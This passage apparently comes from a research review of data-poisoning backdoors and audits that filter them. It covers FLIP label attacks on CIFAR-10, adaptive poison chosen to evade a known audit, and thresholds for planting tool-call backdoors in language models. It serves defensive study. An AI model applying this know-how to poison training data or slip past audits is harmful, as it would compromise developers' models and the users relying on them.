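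Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, which seems to conflict with this. But their fine-tuning datasets always included, alongside the poisoned examples, an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were refused. The datasets therefore already contained the contrast between requests with and without the trigger, which may be why adding more clean data had so little effect.

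An auditor should therefore test a suspect batch in the mixture that the developer plans to use. Padding the batch with generic data could hide the problem again. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data brought the rate of German answers back to 0%. Even with the right mixture, the test reveals the backdoor only if a prompt happens to contain the trigger.

One extra training run per batch is feasible for fine-tuning data, but nobody could repeat pretraining for every suspect batch of web text, and it is unclear whether they would need to. Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and an image classifier, and didn't test pretraining. With 100,000 clean examples, it took about 500 poisoned ones to plant the German backdoor, and the effect faded when poison became so rare that many training batches contained none. In a web-scale corpus, 250 poisoned documents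 would be far rarer than that.

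## Does catching more poison make the trained model safer?

Researchers usually rank audits by how well they separate poisoned examples from clean ones, but developers mostly care about how the model behaves after training on the data the audit kept. Measuring this takes a full training run for each audit, and many papers report only part of the result. Abad and colleagues found that papers reported attack success rates for about 65% of backdoor defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but reported the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs for only 48% and 39%.

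Dey and Islam retrained the model after each of their main audits. Their results, from October 2026, are the most direct evidence on whether a better detector produces a safer model.

### A backdoor made only of labels

The attack they used is FLIP, from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023). The attacker is a labeller who can change labels but not pictures. The attacker trains models on pictures that contain the trigger, records how the parameters change, and then searches for false labels that would cause similar changes in a model trained on the unaltered pictures. Relabelling 1,500 random pictures from the class under attack gave an attack success rate of 23%, while 1,500 labels chosen by FLIP gave 99.8%.

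Jha and colleagues also varied the number of false labels among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10:

| False labels | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 54.9% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 89.9% |

Going by these figures, an audit that cut the false labels from 1,500 to 1,000 would achieve almost nothing, while one that cut them from 500 to 150 would lower the attack success rate by 75 points. The value of extra recall therefore depends heavily on how much poison is left. (The comparison is rough, because the 150 labels in the first row are the ones FLIP rated highest, and the 150 that an audit happens to miss may be weaker.)

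### One change at a time

Dey and Islam flipped 1,500 labels and attacked four pairs of classes, so that a faint wave pattern would make the network classify trucks as deer, dogs as cats, cars as trucks, or cats as dogs. They changed the audit's feature space, statistic or removal rule while keeping the rest fixed. After deleting the flagged images, they trained a new network from scratch with the same recipe, and they repeated the main runs with three random seeds. Their defender has no trusted labels and doesn't know the trigger, the classes involved, or whether an attack has happened.

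The experiments cover only one dataset, one type of network and one amount of poison. Dey and Islam also tried a second trigger, a small patch in one corner, but it worked only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the four-corner version that Jha and colleagues had used. The results below therefore all come from the wave pattern.

### Features that never learned the false labels

The feature space affected detection more than the choice of statistic did. In the dog experiment, using features from the public encoder DINOv2 instead of the poisoned network raised the neighbour test's AUROC from 0.546 to 0.967. AUPRC followed the same pattern for both the neighbour and prototype tests.

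| Source of the features | Neighbours, trucks | Neighbours, dogs | Prototypes, trucks | Prototypes, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Network with correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The poisoned network has learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, while DINOv2 was trained without the labels. The last row is only a control, because anyone who has the correct labels doesn't need an audit.

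A developer who has already trained on the suspect data can filter it by the model's training loss without extra work. To catch 90% of the false labels this way, they would have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck experiment and 29,393 in the dog experiment. With the prototype test on DINOv2 features, they would have to delete 69 and 2,082.

Outside features, such as DINOv2's, help only tests that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering instead looks for a separate group of images within a class. Among images labelled "cat", its AUROC fell from 0.903 on the poisoned network's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's, because the poisoned images form a separate group only in the features of a network trained on them.

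DINOv2 also might not do as well on other datasets. Its features are good enough to classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly from their neighbours alone. Medical scans and satellite pictures look much less like its training data, so its features might not group images of the same class together. Dey and Islam didn't test this.

### The price of protection

For a developer, the most important comparison is with SPECTRE, which Jha and colleagues recommended after finding that it cut FLIP's success rate to 1.7%. Dey and Islam got a similar result with SPECTRE, so the copy they compared with their audit worked about as well as the original. The table shows averages over three training runs.

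| Attack and audit | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer, no audit | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks to deer, prototypes | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs to cats, no audit | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs to cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs to cats, prototypes | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE stopped the truck attack, but only by deleting a fifth of every class, including 8,555 correctly labelled images. Activation clustering and spectral signatures were about as wasteful. In the dog experiment, SPECTRE and spectral signatures never caught 90% of the false labels, even after deleting half of every class.

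Discarding good images reduced accuracy less than these counts suggest. The model trained after SPECTRE was only 1.3 points less accurate on the truck data than the one trained after the prototype audit. A developer can spare a fifth of a class with 5,000 pictures, but not a fifth of 50 pictures of a rare disease. SPECTRE would also discard far fewer good images if it were given the class to search, though a defender wouldn't normally know the class. With that information, it would catch 83% of the false labels in the dog experiment and discard 1,739 good images, close to the prototype audit's 90% and 2,082.

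The prototype audit's scores have no obvious cut-off, so Dey and Islam took one from the neighbour test. They counted the images for which more than half of the neighbours had a different label, and deleted that many images by prototype score. Applying the same 0.5 threshold directly to the basic prototype score would have caught 4.1% of the false truck labels.

The outside encoder also takes less computing time than SPECTRE. Extracting features, scoring the data and training the model once took 1.08 times as long as training alone. SPECTRE needs a network trained on the suspect data before it can start, so it requires two full training runs in total.

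### Where a quarter of the attack survives

After the audit, the attack still succeeded 24.3% of the time for dogs, 24.6% for cars and 24.4% for cats. A network trained with correct labels also calls 6.1% of dogs cats, and subtracting that leaves about a fifth of the attack's own effect in the dog experiment.

To see why trucks were different, Dey and Islam counted the false labels that could pass unnoticed. For every picture of a dog, they counted the cats among its 20 nearest neighbours. If at least half were cats, an attacker could relabel that dog as a cat without the neighbour test flagging it. They found 265 such dogs, but no truck for which at least half the neighbours were deer.

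| Attack | Labels that could pass | AUPRC of the prototype audit | Attack success after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 0.2% |
| Cars to trucks | 72 | 0.789 | 24.6% |
| Cats to dogs | 82 | 0.786 | 24.4% |
| Dogs to cats | 265 | 0.727 | 24.3% |

Detection AUPRC falls steadily as the number of available unnoticeable labels rises. The outcome for the trained model differs only between having none of these labels available and having some, and it was the same with 265 as with 72.

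Even the distinction between zero and non-zero counts rests on one case. Of the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam attacked one of them. A defender also cannot compute the count for a suspect dataset, because it requires the correct labels. The count also understates how much poison an attacker can hide, since several false labels close together make each other look normal.

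### Better scores and worse models

Dey and Islam made every audit delete the same number of images to compare the statistics fairly. They included Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors. It compares each label with the predictions of a classifier that didn't train on that example. All the audits used DINOv2 features.

| Audit | Trucks: AUPRC | Trucks: attack success | Dogs: AUROC | Dogs: AUPRC | Dogs: attack success |
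|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, by count | 0.614 | 8.6% | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbours, by similarity | 0.630 | 11.4% | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototypes | 0.968 | 0.4% | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Prototypes, trimmed | 0.976 | 0.2% | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.584 | 51.3% | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

A developer who picked an audit for the dog data by AUROC would choose Confident Learning (0.959) over the trimmed prototypes (0.951), but would end up with 2.6 times the attack success. The AUROC ordering was also wrong for the car data.

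AUPRC depends more on the top of the ranking and does better here, correctly placing both prototype audits well ahead of the others. But on the truck data, Confident Learning and the simple neighbour count have nearly the same AUPRC, even though the attack still works 51.3% of the time after Confident Learning and only 8.6% after the neighbour count. The neighbour count missed about 130 false labels. If Confident Learning missed around 300, we would expect a gap of roughly this size based on the table from Jha and colleagues.

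Dey and Islam also point to smaller reversals. Scoring neighbours by similarity beat simple counting on both detection measures but gave a slightly worse model both times. These gaps are about three points, and the trimmed prototype audit's result for dogs varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, so these reversals are much weaker evidence than the comparison with Confident Learning.

The problem extends beyond false labels. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which tests a combined detector on medical and ordinary images, describes a configuration in which the attack worked and the detector had a blind spot. According to the paper, reporting only the AUROC for that configuration would have misrepresented how much security the detector provided.

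### An attacker who has the scoring code

So far the attacker has ignored the audit. Dey and Islam next gave the attacker the encoder, the statistic and the defender's code. This adaptive attacker takes FLIP's list of candidate labels, discards any with too high a suspicion score, and uses the most influential of the rest. Because each false label changes its neighbours' scores, the attacker repeats the selection three times.

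In the dog experiment, the prototype audit caught 1.4% of the labels chosen to evade it. The cruder neighbour audit caught 58.5% of the same labels. The neighbour audit is also harder to evade, because its scores are too coarse for the attacker to exploit with small adjustments. At the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could find 579 labels that passed the prototype audit but only 5 that passed the neighbour audit.

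These recall figures suggest that the defender should run whichever of the two tests the attacker has not prepared for. Dey and Islam tried every combination of attack and test in the dog experiment, each time deleting 5% of the data and retraining the model. The table shows attack success rates over three runs, with standard deviations.

| | Neighbour audit | Prototype audit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels chosen to evade the neighbour audit | 13.8% ± 0.8 | 15.8% ± 0.2 |
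| Labels chosen to evade the prototype audit | 22.2% ± 1.7 | 24.2% ± 0.4 |

Switching made the model slightly worse in the first row. It may have made the model slightly better in the second, but three runs are too few to tell. Randomising between two tests helps when each catches the poison built to evade the other, but here the neighbour audit did at least as well in both rows. Based on these results, the defender should run the neighbour audit every time.

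However, making the attack stealthy had already weakened it greatly. Deleting data lowered the attack success rate by only 4 or 5 points in this experiment, so even without an audit these attacks worked less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who ignored the audit. A stronger attacker, who also chose the new labels or reran FLIP's search with stealth as a goal, might avoid much of that loss.

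### When removal stops paying

In the second row of that table, the neighbour audit caught 45.0% of the false labels and the prototype audit caught 28.4%. The resulting models differed by about two points, which could be chance. Dey and Islam conclude that removal saturates, meaning catching more poison beyond some point no longer makes the model safer.

One comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. Both audits missed more than half of the false labels, and the attack success rate was still about 16 points higher than it would be for a network trained on correct labels. The result could also mean that removing poison does little to lower the attack success rate until nearly all of it is gone. The truck experiment fits this explanation better, since the audits that caught most of the poison there did remove the backdoor.

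*SilentCall* (2026) found a sharp threshold in the number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor in a language model. The backdoor was a hidden call to a software tool, tested in 161 training runs of a model with about four billion parameters, and it counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. Once a backdoor was installed, its strength did not depend on the number of poisoned examples.

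With a threshold like this, the same recall can be worth everything or nothing:

| Poisoned examples planted | Caught by the audit | Left in the data | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 40% | 720 | No backdoor |
| 3,000 | 40% | 1,800 | Full backdoor |
| 3,000 | 60% | 1,200 | Probably a full backdoor |
| 3,000 | 80% | 600 | No backdoor |

The table assumes that the poisoned examples an audit misses are as effective as the average one. It also uses a threshold that a defender wouldn't know. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so a developer who relied on the figure of 750 could leave in more than enough poison for a different attack.

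### Other audits judged by retraining

Several audits from 2026 support the view that removing nearly all the poison gives a safe model. Yang and colleagues, whose filter uses a few trusted images per class, caught more than 99.5% of the poison on average on each of three image datasets. After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1%, and accuracy was within 0.3 points of that achieved by removing exactly the poisoned images. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) trained a reference model to learn the backdoor on purpose, which is easier than learning from clean data alone, and used it to identify the poison. They report near-perfect removal of the backdoor with negligible loss of accuracy.

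In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency with more exceptions. They filtered collections of images paired with text by looking for patterns that an effective attack has to repeat, such as one phrase attached to many unrelated pictures. Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The attack's remaining effect was at most 1% in 13 cases but higher in the other six, despite the high average removal rate. In stress tests, they also found adaptive attacks that got past the filter, and collections from which it deleted data even though they contained no poison.

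Deleting clean examples may do less harm in web data than in CIFAR-10. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that slightly more false positives did not hurt the retrained model, because the clean pairs its detectors flagged were mostly noise that didn't help training.

Other results are less encouraging. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested poison detectors for developers who start from a pretrained encoder instead of training a whole network. None of the detectors caught enough of the poison or led to a backdoor-free classifier. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with default settings. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the average attack success rate after using spectral signatures was 63.5% when 1% of the data was poisoned and 79.6% when 5% was.

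The same experiments show why a low attack success rate isn't enough either. With 1% poison, a defence called AIBD cut the rate to 0.1%, but only by damaging the model so badly that it classified just 2.9% of ordinary images correctly.

Draganov and colleagues retrained language models after applying each of their filters. The filters had small effects on attack success, and recall predicted those effects poorly. Their informed judge caught 1.4% of the poison promoting Catholicism and 5.8% of the poison promoting the United Kingdom. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the Catholicism attack succeeded 46% of the time after the judge's deletions and 66% after random deletions. For the United Kingdom attack, the rates were 32% and 36%. Each rate comes from 50 questions, so chance could explain much of this pattern.

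Researchers can follow Dey and Islam's advice to judge an audit by the retrained model because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A developer with suspect data doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure the attack success rate. They can measure accuracy, but in the truck experiment the backdoor lowered it by only about three points, which a developer could easily attribute to ordinary label noise. They can also plant a harmless backdoor of their own in a copy of the data, audit the copy, retrain, and see whether the trigger still works. This takes at least one extra training run, which is practical for an image classifier and for most fine-tuning, but not for pretraining a large language model. It also tests the audit only against the attack the developer thought of.
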